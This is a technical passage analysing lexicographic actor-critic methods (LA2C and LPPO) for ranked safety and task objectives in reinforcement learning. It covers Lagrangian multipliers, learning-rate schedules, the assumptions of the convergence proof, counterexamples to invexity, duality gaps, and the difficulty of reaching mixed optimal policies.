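As a small example, let the only parameter be $p$, the probability of choosing policy C over policy B from the earlier table at the start of an episode. The safety return is $10 - 0.1p$ and the task return is $5 + 95p$. The safety return is highest at $p = 0$, so $k_1 = 10$. With a tolerance of 0.01, $p$ can be at most 0.1, so the highest task return is 14.5.

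The Lagrangian method replaces the constraints with prices. Each higher objective gets a multiplier $\lambda_j \ge 0$, and the function to optimise becomes

$$L_i(\theta, \lambda) = K_i(\theta) + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \lambda_j \big(K_j(\theta) - k_j + \tau\big)$$

The solution is a saddle point, where $\theta$ makes $L_i$ as large as possible and $\lambda$ makes it as small as possible. In the example,

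$$L_2(p, \lambda_1) = 5 + 95p + \lambda_1(0.01 - 0.1p)$$

If $\lambda_1$ is below 950, this is largest at $p = 1$, where it equals $100 - 0.09\lambda_1$. If $\lambda_1$ is above 950, it is largest at $p = 0$, where it equals $5 + 0.01\lambda_1$. The maximum therefore falls until $\lambda_1 = 950$ and rises after that, so its lowest value is 14.5, the same as the best task return under the constraint.

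The weighted sum had the same break-even weight of 950, but a designer could calculate it only if they knew the returns. Here the agent has to find it by trial and error.

### The updates

To look for the saddle point, the agent moves $\theta$ up the gradient of $L_i$ and $\lambda$ down it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \Gamma_\theta\big[\theta + \beta_i\, \nabla_\theta \hat L_i(\theta, \lambda)\big]$$

$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_j + \eta\,(\hat k_j - \tau - \hat K_j(\theta))\big)$$

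The gradient of $L_i$ is the gradient of $K_i$ plus $\lambda_j$ times the gradient of each higher-priority $K_j$. The hats mark estimates from experience, and $\beta_i$ and $\eta$ are learning rates. $\Gamma_\theta$ moves the parameters back into their permitted range, such as 0 to 1 for $p$.

With $\eta = 0.1$, the multiplier rises by $0.1 \times (10 - 0.01 - 9.9) = 0.009$ per step if the agent always chooses C, and falls by $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$ per step if it always chooses B. It can't fall any faster because the safety return never exceeds 10, so the margin never exceeds the tolerance.

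Each objective also has a critic $V_i$ with parameters $w_i$, which supplies the advantage estimates for that objective. A standard temporal-difference update trains it at a rate $\alpha$:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\, \delta^i_t\, \nabla_{w_i} V_i(s_t)$$

Skalse and colleagues shrink the tolerance to zero during training, faster than any of the policy's learning rates. Shrinking the tolerance too fast can make lexicographic Q-learning fail, but the multiplier is less sensitive to this because it adds up many small corrections, so independent errors in $\hat K_j$ largely cancel.

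An error in $\hat k_j$ persists because the agent keeps the value it recorded. If it records a safety return of 9.97 instead of 10, the policy can choose C with probability 0.3 even when the tolerance has shrunk to almost nothing. If it records 10.03, no policy meets the constraint and the multiplier grows forever. The second error is less harmful to safety, but noise in the safety gradient then obscures the task gradient, as it does with a huge fixed weight.

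### One gradient with moving weights

The agent does not finish one constrained problem before starting the next, so at every step it applies the updates for all of them. With two objectives, the first problem has no constraints and contributes $\beta_1 \nabla \hat K_1$. The second contributes $\beta_2(\nabla \hat K_2 + \lambda_1 \nabla \hat K_1)$. Together they give

$$(\beta_1 + \lambda_1\beta_2)\,\nabla \hat K_1 + \beta_2\,\nabla \hat K_2$$

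For $m$ objectives, the same sorting of terms gives a single step along $\sum_i c_i \nabla \hat K_i$, where

$$c_i = \beta_i + \lambda_i \sum_{j=i+1}^{m} \beta_j$$

With three objectives, for example, $c_1 = \beta_1 + \lambda_1(\beta_2 + \beta_3)$, $c_2 = \beta_2 + \lambda_2\beta_3$ and $c_3 = \beta_3$. The multiplier $\lambda_1$ protects the first objective from the other two.

The policy gradient is proportional to the advantage, so the agent can also add up the weighted advantages first and take one ordinary policy-gradient step with $\sum_i c_i \widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_i$. If overtaking has an advantage of −0.02 for safety and +2 for progress, the step makes overtaking more likely as long as $c_1$ is less than 100 times $c_2$.

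Each single step is therefore a step for a weighted sum, which may seem to bring back all the earlier trouble with weights. But the weight on the first objective relative to the second is

$$\frac{c_1}{c_2} = \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2} + \lambda_1$$

and both terms move. The first grows without limit if $\beta_2$ shrinks faster than $\beta_1$, so it eventually passes any break-even weight, whether that is 950 or 95,000. The second rises for as long as safety is below its recorded value. A fixed weight does neither, and if the designer sets it too low, more training won't help.

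How soon the moving weight gets high enough is another matter, and it depends on the learning rates.

### Learning at several speeds

The theory behind the learning rates is stochastic approximation, which looks for a value $x$ with $h(x) = 0$ when one can only observe $h$ with noise:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n\big(h(x_n) + \text{noise}\big)$$

For example, if $h(x) = \mu - x$ and $a_n = 1/(n+1)$, then $x_n$ is the running average of noisy observations of $\mu$. As in Q-learning, the step sizes must have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. As the steps get smaller, the noise averages out and $x_n$ follows a solution of the differential equation $\dot x = h(x)$.

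In an actor-critic method, the actor and the critic each depend on what the other has learned so far. Nested loops can handle this by fully evaluating the policy before each small improvement, but this takes a lot of experience. Deb and Bhatnagar (2021), in *N-Timescale Stochastic Approximation*, describe the usual alternative, which is to update both at every step while the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's shrinks to zero. The policy then hardly changes while the critic settles, so the result approaches that of the nested loops.

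A toy case shows why the ratio matters. Let $y$ increase by $b$ at every step, and let $x$ follow it by the rule $x \leftarrow x + a(y - x)$. Once the gap is steady, $x$ must also move by $b$ per step, so $a(y - x) = b$ and $x$ trails $y$ by the ratio $b/a$. One can treat $x$ as having caught up when this ratio is 0.01, but not when it is 0.25.

Constrained actor-critic methods normally update the critic fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so that the policy has time to respond to each multiplier value before that value changes.

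LA2C and LPPO depart from the standard theory by repeating the last two speeds for each objective. Deb and Bhatnagar give each quantity its own step size and require it to have exactly one resting point for any values of the slower quantities. In LA2C and LPPO, the same parameters $\theta$ move at several speeds at once. The first objective also has many resting points whenever policies tie for best on it, which is the case the ranking is meant to handle.

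### Six rates for two objectives

Skalse and colleagues use one rate $\alpha$ for all critics, a policy rate $\beta_i$ for each objective, and multiplier rates $\eta_0, \dots, \eta_m$. Two objectives therefore need six rates. Each must lie between 0 and 1, have an infinite sum and have a finite sum of squares. For every $i$ from 1 to $m$, the rates must also satisfy

$$\frac{\beta_i}{\alpha} \to 0, \qquad \frac{\eta_i}{\beta_i} \to 0, \qquad \frac{\beta_i}{\eta_{i-1}} \to 0$$

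The simplest candidates have the form $t^{-p}$, where $t$ is the step number. The sum is infinite if $p$ is at most 1, and the sum of squares is finite if $p$ is above 0.5, so all the exponents have to fit between these two limits. The following choice works:

| Rate | Used for | Exponent $p$ | Value after a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Critics | 0.55 | 0.00050 |
| $\eta_0$ | Multipliers, at the start | 0.6 | 0.00025 |
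| $\beta_1$ | Policy, objective 1 | 0.7 | 0.000063 |
| $\eta_1$ | Multipliers, once objective 1 has converged | 0.8 | 0.000016 |
| $\beta_2$ | Policy, objective 2 | 0.9 | 0.0000040 |
| $\eta_2$ | Multipliers, once objective 2 has converged | 1.0 | 0.0000010 |

After a million steps, $\beta_2$ is still about 6 per cent of $\beta_1$, and $\eta_1$ is about a quarter of $\beta_1$. $\eta_1$ would take $10^{20}$ steps to fall to 1 per cent of $\beta_1$.

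The weight on safety grows just as slowly. The ratio $\beta_1/\beta_2$ equals $t^{0.2}$, which is about 16 after a million steps and reaches 950 only after about $8 \times 10^{14}$ steps. The multiplier $\lambda_1$ doesn't make up the difference. The first million values of $\eta_1$ add up to about 75, so even if safety were 0.1 too low at every step, $\lambda_1$ would reach only 7.5. With $\eta_2$ in place of $\eta_1$, it would reach 1.4. In the B and C example, the total weight would then be at most about 23, far below 950, so the agent would still prefer C.

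With $m$ objectives, the $2m+1$ rates from $\eta_0$ to $\eta_m$ must have increasing exponents between 0.5 and 1. Even spacing leaves gaps of just under $1/(4m)$, so the gaps shrink as objectives are added. The table gives the best separation that this spacing allows after a million steps.

| Objectives | Rates | Gap between exponents | Each rate as a share of the next faster one | $\beta_{i+1}$ as a share of $\beta_i$ |
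|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.125 | 18% | 3% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.083 | 32% | 10% |
| 5 | 12 | 0.05 | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 22 | 0.025 | 71% | 50% |

With ten objectives, the second-ranked objective moves the policy half as fast as the first after a million steps. This gives the first objective little priority over the second unless the multipliers add more.

A designer can avoid the crowding by multiplying the slower rates by small constants, which the conditions allow. If $\beta_2$ is $0.001\,t^{-0.9}$, safety has a thousand times the weight of the task from the first step. The agent then also learns the task a thousand times more slowly, and choosing the constant is much like choosing a weight.

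As far as the published settings show, the 2022 experiments did not follow such schedules closely. Skalse and colleagues list a single learning rate per environment, either 0.001 or 0.01, for the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its size, so multiplying all the $c_i$ by the same number hardly changes the step, and only their ratios matter.

The later gradient-projection method of Qiu and colleagues avoids most of these rates. It has no multipliers, and its convergence theorem requires only two rates, one for the critic and one for the policy.

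### The algorithm step by step

The agent starts with arbitrary parameters for the policy, critics and multipliers, and with $\eta = \eta_0$. It then repeats three operations until $\theta$ stops changing:

1. It takes an action and observes the next state and the vector of rewards.
2. It goes through the objectives in order of priority. If $\hat K_i$ has not yet converged, it records the current value as $\hat k_i$. Otherwise it leaves $\hat k_i$ alone and sets $\eta$ to $\eta_i$. In both cases it updates the critic $w_i$ and the multiplier $\lambda_i$.
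3. It updates $\theta$ with the combined gradient.

If the multipliers start at zero, each stays at zero until its objective has converged. Before then, $\hat k_i$ and $\hat K_i$ are equal, so the update subtracts $\eta\tau$ from the multiplier and the maximum with zero sets it back to zero. The rate $\eta_0$ therefore has no effect in this case.

The order of operations also determines the learning rate for $\lambda_1$. Each pass begins with objective 1. Once that has converged, the agent sets $\eta$ to $\eta_1$ and immediately updates $\lambda_1$, so $\lambda_1$ always changes at the rate $\eta_1$. This is faster than $\beta_2$, the policy's learning rate for the second objective. The published algorithm therefore doesn't match its convergence proof, which assumes the slower rate $\eta_2$ at this stage so that the policy can settle before $\lambda_1$ changes.

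A bigger gap is that Skalse and colleagues leave the convergence test to the programmer. An objective's value can level off for a thousand steps and then rise again, and if the agent records $\hat k_i$ during the pause, the constraint will be too lax. They also don't say whether an objective can lose its converged status. If it can, the standard for safety may keep falling. Training on the second objective lowers safety's value, safety no longer passes the test because its value is changing, and the agent records the lower value as the new standard. A programmer can prevent this by making the status permanent or by never letting $\hat k_i$ decrease.

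In her bachelor's thesis, *Lexicographic Proximal Policy Optimization for Ethical Multi-Agent Learning*, Torquet Luna (2024) had to fill this gap when she adapted LPPO to two agents that gather apples and can donate them, with donating as the first objective and gathering as the second. After each round of updates, her program compares the latest loss on the first objective with the average of recent losses. If the difference is large, it sets the multiplier to that difference times $\eta$. If the difference is small or negative, it sets the multiplier to zero. Because the multiplier never accumulates, a small but lasting shortfall cannot push it up to a high value such as 950. She found the values of $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\eta$ by an extensive search, in part by matching the behaviour of an ordinary PPO agent trained on a weighted sum. She also reports that the code released with the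 2022 paper did not reproduce its results, though this is one student's experience with software that relied on outdated libraries.

### From LA2C to LPPO

LA2C and LPPO differ only in $K_i$. LA2C uses the ordinary policy gradient, and LPPO uses the PPO objective with its KL penalty, which allows several steps per batch of experience. With a single objective, they reduce to ordinary A2C and PPO.

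In LPPO each objective brings its own copy of the KL penalty. The copies add up, and the combined objective is

$$\sum_{i=1}^m c_i\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\,\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_{i,t}\right] - \kappa \left(\sum_{i=1}^m c_i\right) D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

This is the objective of ordinary PPO with a combined advantage, up to a constant factor. The same shortcut fails for the clipped version of PPO, which Torquet Luna used. Suppose an action has become 1.3 times as likely as before, clipping starts at 1.2, and the action's advantages are +1 and −1 with equal weights. If the program clips each objective separately, clipping removes the positive term's gradient, and the negative term pushes the probability back down. If it adds the advantages first, as Torquet Luna's program does, they cancel and the probability gets no push in either direction.

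A more serious complication is that the multiplier update uses the value of $K_i$, not just its gradient. It compares the current $\hat K_j$ with the recorded $\hat k_j$, so both must measure how well the policy performs, which the usual PPO objective doesn't do. At the start of each batch, the new and old policies are the same, so the probability ratio is 1 and both the KL divergence and the average advantage are 0. The objective is therefore zero whether the safety return is 10 or 8. A2C differentiates the log-probability of an action times its advantage, which is not the return either.

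A program should therefore estimate $\hat K_j$ and $\hat k_j$ from the rewards or the critic, and use the PPO or A2C expression only for the gradient. The version of LPPO in the convergence result replaces the advantage with the Q-function, which also helps because the average Q-value reflects the level of return. Torquet Luna's test compares losses, so it responds to fluctuations in the loss and could miss a slow decline in the return.

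### All objectives at once, or one after another

The alternative to these rates is to train on the first objective alone until it converges, record $k_1$, then train on the second under a fixed constraint, and so on. Skalse and colleagues agree that this leads to a correct solution, but object that it can be slow and waste experience when many policies tie for the first objective. The first stage then ends at an arbitrary one of these policies, which may be far from the one that is best for the second objective. An agent that pursues both objectives from the start can move toward that best policy straight away.

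They claim that the simultaneous method reaches the same result as the sequential one. It may do so in the limit, but the B and C example shows that it can settle on the wrong choice long before then. Suppose training starts at $p = 0.5$ with the six rates above. The safety gradient with respect to $p$ is −0.1 and the task gradient is 95, so $p$ rises to 1 almost immediately. The safety return levels off at 9.9, the convergence test passes, and the agent records $\hat k_1 = 9.9$. Choosing C now satisfies the constraint, so $\lambda_1$ stays at zero. Only the slow growth of $\beta_1/\beta_2$ can correct the mistake, and that takes $8 \times 10^{14}$ steps. Sequential training would have recorded 10, because its first stage trains on safety alone.

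The example is extreme, since the task gradient is 950 times as large as the safety gradient. Dividing the task reward by 1,000 would fix the imbalance, but a designer who knew to do that could also have chosen the right weight. Qiu and colleagues argue that LPPO needs threshold tuning for a similar reason, since its thresholds have to match the scale of the rewards.

Skalse and colleagues compared the simultaneous and sequential versions of LA2C and LPPO in CartSafe, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole and incurs a cost for leaving a safe region. The two versions incurred similar costs, and the choice between them had only a modest effect on reward. CartSafe is one small task with two objectives, so these results are weak evidence about problems where the rewards differ greatly in scale. When safety is the first objective, the sequential version lets a designer inspect the recorded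 safety level before the second objective has influenced it.

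## What the convergence proof for lexicographic A2C and PPO assumes

Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 3 assumes that the ordinary algorithm converges with one reward and extends that guarantee to ranked rewards. If A2C finds a local optimum for one reward, LA2C finds a local lexicographic optimum for any number of rewards. The same holds for PPO and LPPO, with global optima instead of local ones.

The theorem has four assumptions:

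1. The rewards are bounded, and the policy is twice continuously differentiable in its parameters $\theta$.
2. All objectives use the same form of $K_i$, for example the PPO objective.
3. For any fixed policy, each critic settles on a limit $w_i^*(\theta)$.
4. With a single reward, the algorithm converges to a local or global optimum, up to some error.

For each objective, the result holds up to an error $\epsilon_i$ that depends on how well the networks can represent policies and values. Read literally, the theorem is about the limit of the *expected* parameters, which need not describe any single run. If half of all runs end at $\theta = 1$ and half at $\theta = -1$, the expected parameter is 0, and the policy at 0 may be bad. The two corollaries are stated as convergence with probability one, which avoids this problem.

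### Local optima for LA2C

Corollary 1 applies to linear critics, $V_i(s) = w_i^\top \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is a fixed list of features of the state. It requires finite sets of states and actions, a policy whose action probabilities vary smoothly with $\theta$, and two further conditions, one on the states and one on the features.

The states must form an irreducible Markov chain under every permitted policy, so the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A crash that ends the episode violates this condition unless the reset to a new start counts as an ordinary transition. Softmax policies, which turn a score for each action into a probability, can satisfy the condition because they never reduce a probability to zero. For the same reason, they never completely stop taking an unsafe action, so if the scores are bounded, some of the safety error never goes away.

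The critic's features must be linearly independent, and no weighted sum of them may equal 1 in every state. The second condition makes sense for long-run average rewards, where adding a constant to all values changes nothing and the critic could otherwise drift. The corollary also imposes it on discounted values, which do not have this ambiguity. This rules out a lookup table, which has one feature per state, because giving every feature a weight of 1 produces 1 everywhere. The critic must therefore have fewer features than there are states, so it will usually get some values wrong, which adds to $\epsilon_i$.

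### Global optima for LPPO

Corollary 2 guarantees global optima under much stricter conditions. The policy must be a softmax over the outputs of a two-layer neural network, and each critic must be a two-layer network that estimates a Q-function. The set of actions must be finite, the set of states must be compact (closed and bounded), and the initial weights must come from specified random distributions. The critics must also be able to represent the true Q-function of every policy exactly, but a finite-width network of this type can represent only piecewise linear functions, and few true Q-functions are piecewise linear.

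There is also a condition on how widely the agent's experience is spread. If we write each state-action pair as a vector, then for some constant $c$, every policy $\pi$, every vector $z$ and every $\zeta > 0$,

$$\Pr_\pi\big(|z^\top (s,a)| \le \zeta\big) \le \frac{c\,\zeta}{\|z\|}$$

This condition fails if any single pair has positive probability. When $z$ is perpendicular to that pair, the left side never drops below the pair's probability, while the right side goes to zero as $\zeta$ does. The condition therefore excludes every problem with finitely many states, such as a grid world. It also excludes problems with a fixed starting state, because that state accounts for at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the discounted experience. Corollary 1 needs finitely many states and Corollary 2 needs infinitely many, so no problem meets the conditions of both.

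Skalse and colleagues add that the error vanishes as the networks become infinitely wide, provided the weight $\kappa$ on the KL penalty is above 1. Their own bound does not support this. For one reward, after $K$ policy updates and with all network errors gone, the bound on the remaining shortfall is

$$\frac{\log|A| + M\sum_{k} \kappa_k^{-2}}{(1-\gamma)\sum_{k} \kappa_k^{-1}}$$

where $M$ is a constant and $\kappa_k$ the penalty weight at update $k$. If the weight stays at 2, the bound tends to $M/(2(1-\gamma))$, which is $50M$ at a discount factor of 0.99. It does tend to zero if $\kappa_k$ grows like $\sqrt{k}$, so the penalty has to get stricter as training goes on.

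The bound also applies to a policy drawn at random from all those visited during training. Theorem 3 requires the policy itself to converge, and a sequence of policies can be good on average without converging.

### The proof in order

The proof is by induction over the objectives. It uses the separate learning rates to treat quantities that update more slowly as fixed and those that update faster as converged.

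1. The critics learn fastest, so they reach their limits $w_i^*(\theta)$ for the current policy.
2. Objective 1 has no constraints, so training on it is the ordinary single-reward problem, and assumption 4 supplies the optimum.
3. For objective $i$, suppose that the policy is already lexicographically optimal for the objectives above it, so the recorded values $k_j$ no longer change. With the multipliers fixed, $\theta$ climbs the Lagrangian $L_i$. Skalse and colleagues argue that $L_i$ is invex, which means that the climb ends at a maximum.
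4. The multipliers learn slowest. They descend $L_i$, which is linear in them, until they reach its minimum. The result is a saddle point.
5. The saddle point solves the constrained problem up to a duality gap. This gap plus the critic's error gives $\epsilon_i$.

Each of the last three steps has a weakness.

### Invexity

A differentiable function $f$ is invex, in the version for maximisation, if there is a vector-valued function $g$ such that for all $x_1$ and $x_2$

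$$f(x_1) - f(x_2) \le g(x_1, x_2)^\top \nabla f(x_2)$$

If the gradient at $x_2$ is zero, the right side is zero, so no other point is better than $x_2$. Gradient ascent on an invex function therefore cannot get stuck at a point that is not a global maximum.

The fact that gradient ascent on $K_1$ reaches an optimum does not prove that $K_1$ is invex, although Skalse and colleagues infer this. For example, $-(x^2-1)^2$ has two equally good maxima, at 1 and −1, and gradient ascent reaches one of them from every starting point except 0. But the function is not invex, because its gradient is zero at 0, which is not a maximum.

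They then infer that $L_i$ is invex because it is a linear combination of invex functions, but such combinations are not always invex. Suppose a policy has one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 10, with $K_1 = \theta$ and $K_2 = -0.95\,\theta + 0.5 \sin\theta$. $K_1$ increases over the whole range and $K_2$ decreases, so gradient ascent on either one alone reaches its maximum at an endpoint. With a multiplier of 1, their sum is $0.05\,\theta + 0.5 \sin\theta$. Ascent from 0 then stops at $\theta = 1.67$, where the sum is 0.58, although it reaches 0.90 at $\theta = 7.95$. Nobody appears to have raised this elementary counterexample against the paper in print.

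The error matters mainly for LPPO. The convergence result for LA2C is only to a local optimum, and gradient ascent on a smooth sum normally reaches one whether or not the sum is invex.

When all objectives have the same discount factor, there is a repair. As Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, point out, a weighted sum of returns is then the return of one combined reward:

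$$J_i(\pi) + \sum_{j<i} \lambda_j J_j(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big(r_{i,t} + \sum_{j<i} \lambda_j r_{j,t}\Big)\right]$$

For fixed multipliers, step 3 is therefore an ordinary problem with one reward, so the single-reward guarantee applies. If that guarantee holds for every bounded reward, the sine example cannot occur. The critics still work because the combined Q-function is the same weighted sum of their separate Q-functions. However, a large multiplier magnifies the safety critic's errors, just as a large fixed weight would.

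The repair fails when the discount factors differ, which the definition of a multi-objective MDP allows. Take a single state with two actions. Action X earns a reward of 1 on an objective with discount factor 0.5 and multiplier 10, and action Y earns a reward of 1 on an objective with discount factor 0.9 and multiplier 1. At step $t$, X is worth $10 \times 0.5^t$ and Y is worth $0.9^t$. The best plan is to take X four times and Y ever after, for a total of 25.3, while always taking X gives 20 and always taking Y gives 10. With a single reward and a single discount factor, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the state. No such policy can carry out this plan, so no combined reward can replace the weighted sum.

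### Slater's condition and the duality gap

The constrained problem is to find $\max_\theta \min_\lambda L_i$. The inner minimum is unbounded below for any policy that violates a constraint, so only policies that meet the constraints can attain the maximum. The algorithm instead searches for $\min_\lambda \max_\theta L_i$, where the policy is optimized for fixed multipliers. This value is at least as large as the first, and the difference between them is the duality gap.

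Paternain and colleagues prove that constrained MDPs with bounded rewards have no duality gap, provided that the policy can be any function of the state and that some policy meets all the constraints with room to spare (Slater's condition). For any two policies and any weighted average of their returns, some policy achieves that average on every objective. The best task return, plotted against the required level of safety, is therefore a concave curve. The optimal multiplier is the steepness of this curve, the task return gained per unit of safety given up. For B and C, the curve is a straight line with a steepness of 950.

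The result requires fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a range of possible transition probabilities in which the duality gap is positive. The gap vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value.

A neural network cannot represent every policy, and this also opens a gap. Suppose that for any policy the network can match the action probabilities in each state up to a total difference of $\epsilon_\theta$. Paternain and colleagues then show that the value found by the multiplier method falls short of the true optimum by at most

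$$\big(B_i + \|\lambda_\xi\|_1\, B\big)\,\frac{\epsilon_\theta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_i$ and $B$ are the largest rewards on objective $i$ and on the constrained objectives, and $\|\lambda_\xi\|_1$ is the sum of the multipliers. These multipliers belong to a stricter problem, in which every constraint is tighter by $\xi = B\epsilon_\theta/(1-\gamma)$. In their test, an agent had to cross a grid world by a safe bridge instead of a shorter, unsafe one. The gap grew as they made the policy's representation of the grid coarser, and with a very coarse one the agent learned no successful policy.

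Skalse and colleagues adopt this bound, though they omit the division by $1-\gamma$ in the term for objective $i$. But a lexicographic constraint can be tightened by at most $\tau$, because it already requires the best attainable value minus $\tau$. If $\xi$ is larger than $\tau$, the tighter problem has no solution and its multiplier is infinite. With rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an $\epsilon_\theta$ of 0.001, $\xi$ is 0.1, so the bound is infinite for any tolerance below 0.1. Since the algorithm shrinks the tolerance to zero, the bound eventually becomes infinite for every imperfect network. The proof then puts no limit on the policy's error, though this doesn't show that the policy is bad.

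### A multiplier that never settles

A perfect network would not save step 4, in which the multipliers are supposed to converge. Let the objectives be $K_1 = -\theta^2$ and $K_2 = \theta$. The lexicographic optimum is $\theta = 0$. With a tolerance $\tau$, the constraint is $\theta^2 \le \tau$, so the best permitted choice is $\theta = \sqrt{\tau}$. The Lagrangian is

$$L_2(\theta, \lambda) = \theta + \lambda(\tau - \theta^2)$$

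For a given multiplier it is largest at $\theta = 1/(2\lambda)$. The two expressions for $\theta$ agree when $\lambda = 1/(2\sqrt{\tau})$.

| Tolerance | Best permitted $\theta$ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 500 |

As the tolerance shrinks, the policy approaches the optimum and the multiplier grows without limit. At a tolerance of zero there is no saddle point, because every finite multiplier leaves $\theta$ slightly above 0. The error bound contains the multiplier, so it loosens as the policy improves. From the top row to the bottom, the policy comes a hundred times closer to the optimum, while the factor $1 + \lambda$ rises from 6 to 501.

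The multiplier may also grow too slowly. With the six example rates for two objectives, the tolerance has to be below about 0.000004 after a million steps, which requires a multiplier of at least 250. If $\theta$ stays between −1 and 1, the multiplier can be at most 75 by then. The policy still approaches 0, because the ratio of the learning rates $\beta_1/\beta_2$ also adds weight to the first objective. So the theorem's conclusion is correct in this example, but not for the reason given in the proof.

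This calculation, too, is not a published criticism. It does not depend on an artificial choice of objectives, because the same thing happens in the kind of problem that Corollary 2 covers. Suppose the state is a number $s$ drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and the agent makes one decision. The cautious action earns nothing on either objective, while the risky one loses $s$ on safety and earns 1 on the task. With a tolerance $\tau$ on the expected safety return, the agent should take the risky action whenever $s$ is below $\sqrt{2\tau}$, and the multiplier is $1/\sqrt{2\tau}$. No finite multiplier deters the agent in every state, because when $s$ is small enough the task reward outweighs the weighted safety loss.

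With finitely many states and actions, the multiplier stays finite because the curve of task return against safety is piecewise linear and has a maximum steepness. Once the weight on safety exceeds that maximum, every policy that maximises the weighted sum is lexicographically optimal. A shrinking tolerance is therefore much less risky in the setting of Corollary 1 than in that of Corollary 2.

Later papers measure this difficulty by the Slater slack, the margin by which some policy can satisfy a constraint. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the optimal multiplier of roughly $2/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$, for rewards between 0 and 1 and a slack of $\zeta$. In a lexicographic problem the slack can't exceed the tolerance, so with a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is at least about 20,000.

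### When the best policy is a mixture

One could keep the tolerance fixed so that the multiplier stays finite. This leads to a different problem. Suppose an agent chooses once between an action worth 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, and another worth 0 and 1. If $p$ is the probability of the first action and the tolerance is 0.1, the constraint is $p \ge 0.9$, so the best policy mixes the actions in proportions of 0.9 and 0.1. The Lagrangian is

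$$L_2(p, \lambda) = (1-p) + \lambda(p - 0.9)$$

Its slope in $p$ is $\lambda - 1$, so the best response is $p = 0$ when $\lambda < 1$ and $p = 1$ when $\lambda > 1$. When $\lambda = 1$, all values of $p$ are equally good. The right policy is among them, but the slope is zero, so the gradient does not move the agent towards it. The proof assumes that the policy's limit $\theta^*(\lambda)$ is a single point for each $\lambda$, which is false at the optimal multiplier.

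The duality gap is zero here, so the algorithm finds the right value and multiplier, but it doesn't find the right policy. If the policy responds quickly, it jumps between $p = 0$ and $p = 1$. The multiplier rises by $0.9\,\eta$ per step while $p = 0$ and falls by $0.1\,\eta$ per step while $p = 1$. Falling takes nine times as long as rising, so the agent takes the first action 90 per cent of the time on average. But the policy at the end of training is likely to be one of the two extremes, and $p = 0$ misses the safety requirement by 0.9.

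Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, identified this failure in constrained problems generally. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in a third place between them, which is the only route from one region to the other. Choosing evenly between the permitted moves solves the problem, but no choice of multipliers leads the agent to this policy. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the agent stays in the corresponding region forever. If both equal 1, every policy is optimal.

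They also explain why such cases should be common. Maximising the Lagrangian at a fixed multiplier is an unconstrained problem, so it always has a deterministic solution. If the constrained optimum is random, the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier must therefore have more than one maximiser.

Shrinking the tolerance to zero, as LA2C and LPPO do, removes the need for a mixture. In the two-action example, the target becomes $p = 1$, and any multiplier above 1 leads to it. A designer therefore has to choose between a fixed tolerance, which may require a random policy that the algorithm can't stay at, and a shrinking one, which may require an unbounded multiplier in problems with infinitely many states.

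### Ways to reach the mixture

One remedy is to average over all the policies visited during training by drawing one at random. Many proofs for constrained reinforcement learning concern this averaged policy, which is correct in the example with two actions. Lu and colleagues object that averaging requires storing every policy, and that the constraint holds only on average over the draw, so the policy drawn may violate it badly.

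Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make the multipliers an input to the policy. The agent learns how to act for every value of the multipliers, which keep changing after training. Each multiplier tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement, and the agent switches behaviour when the deficit gets too large. The long-run averages then satisfy the constraints with probability one. In a simulation with four regions that required 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The method suits monitoring tasks, where the agent can make up for missed time in a region by spending more time there later. It is less suitable for safety, because in the example with two actions the agent would still alternate between stretches of fully safe and fully unsafe behaviour.

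Other remedies change the Lagrangian so that it has a single maximiser. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for being random. With a bonus of weight $h$, the best response in the example becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda - 1)/h}}$$

which rises smoothly with the multiplier and equals 0.9 at $\lambda = 1 + 2.2h$. The bonus has to be small to avoid distorting the solution in general, but a small bonus makes the policy sensitive. At $h = 0.01$, a multiplier that is too low by 0.01 reduces $p$ from 0.9 to 0.77.

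An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) shows that the penalty leaves the optimal value and policy of its constrained problem unchanged and makes the optimisation better behaved. In the example with two actions, a penalty of strength $\rho$ makes the slope at $\lambda = 1$ equal to $\rho(0.9 - p)$ near the solution, so $p$ moves towards 0.9 from both sides. But the penalty is not linear in the return, so the augmented Lagrangian is no longer the return of one combined reward, and the repair for invexity does not apply to it directly.

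Since 2023, several groups have proved last-iterate convergence, meaning that the final policy itself approaches the optimum. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proves it for two algorithms that update the policy and multiplier simultaneously. One adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic penalty on the multiplier, and the other uses optimistic gradient steps.

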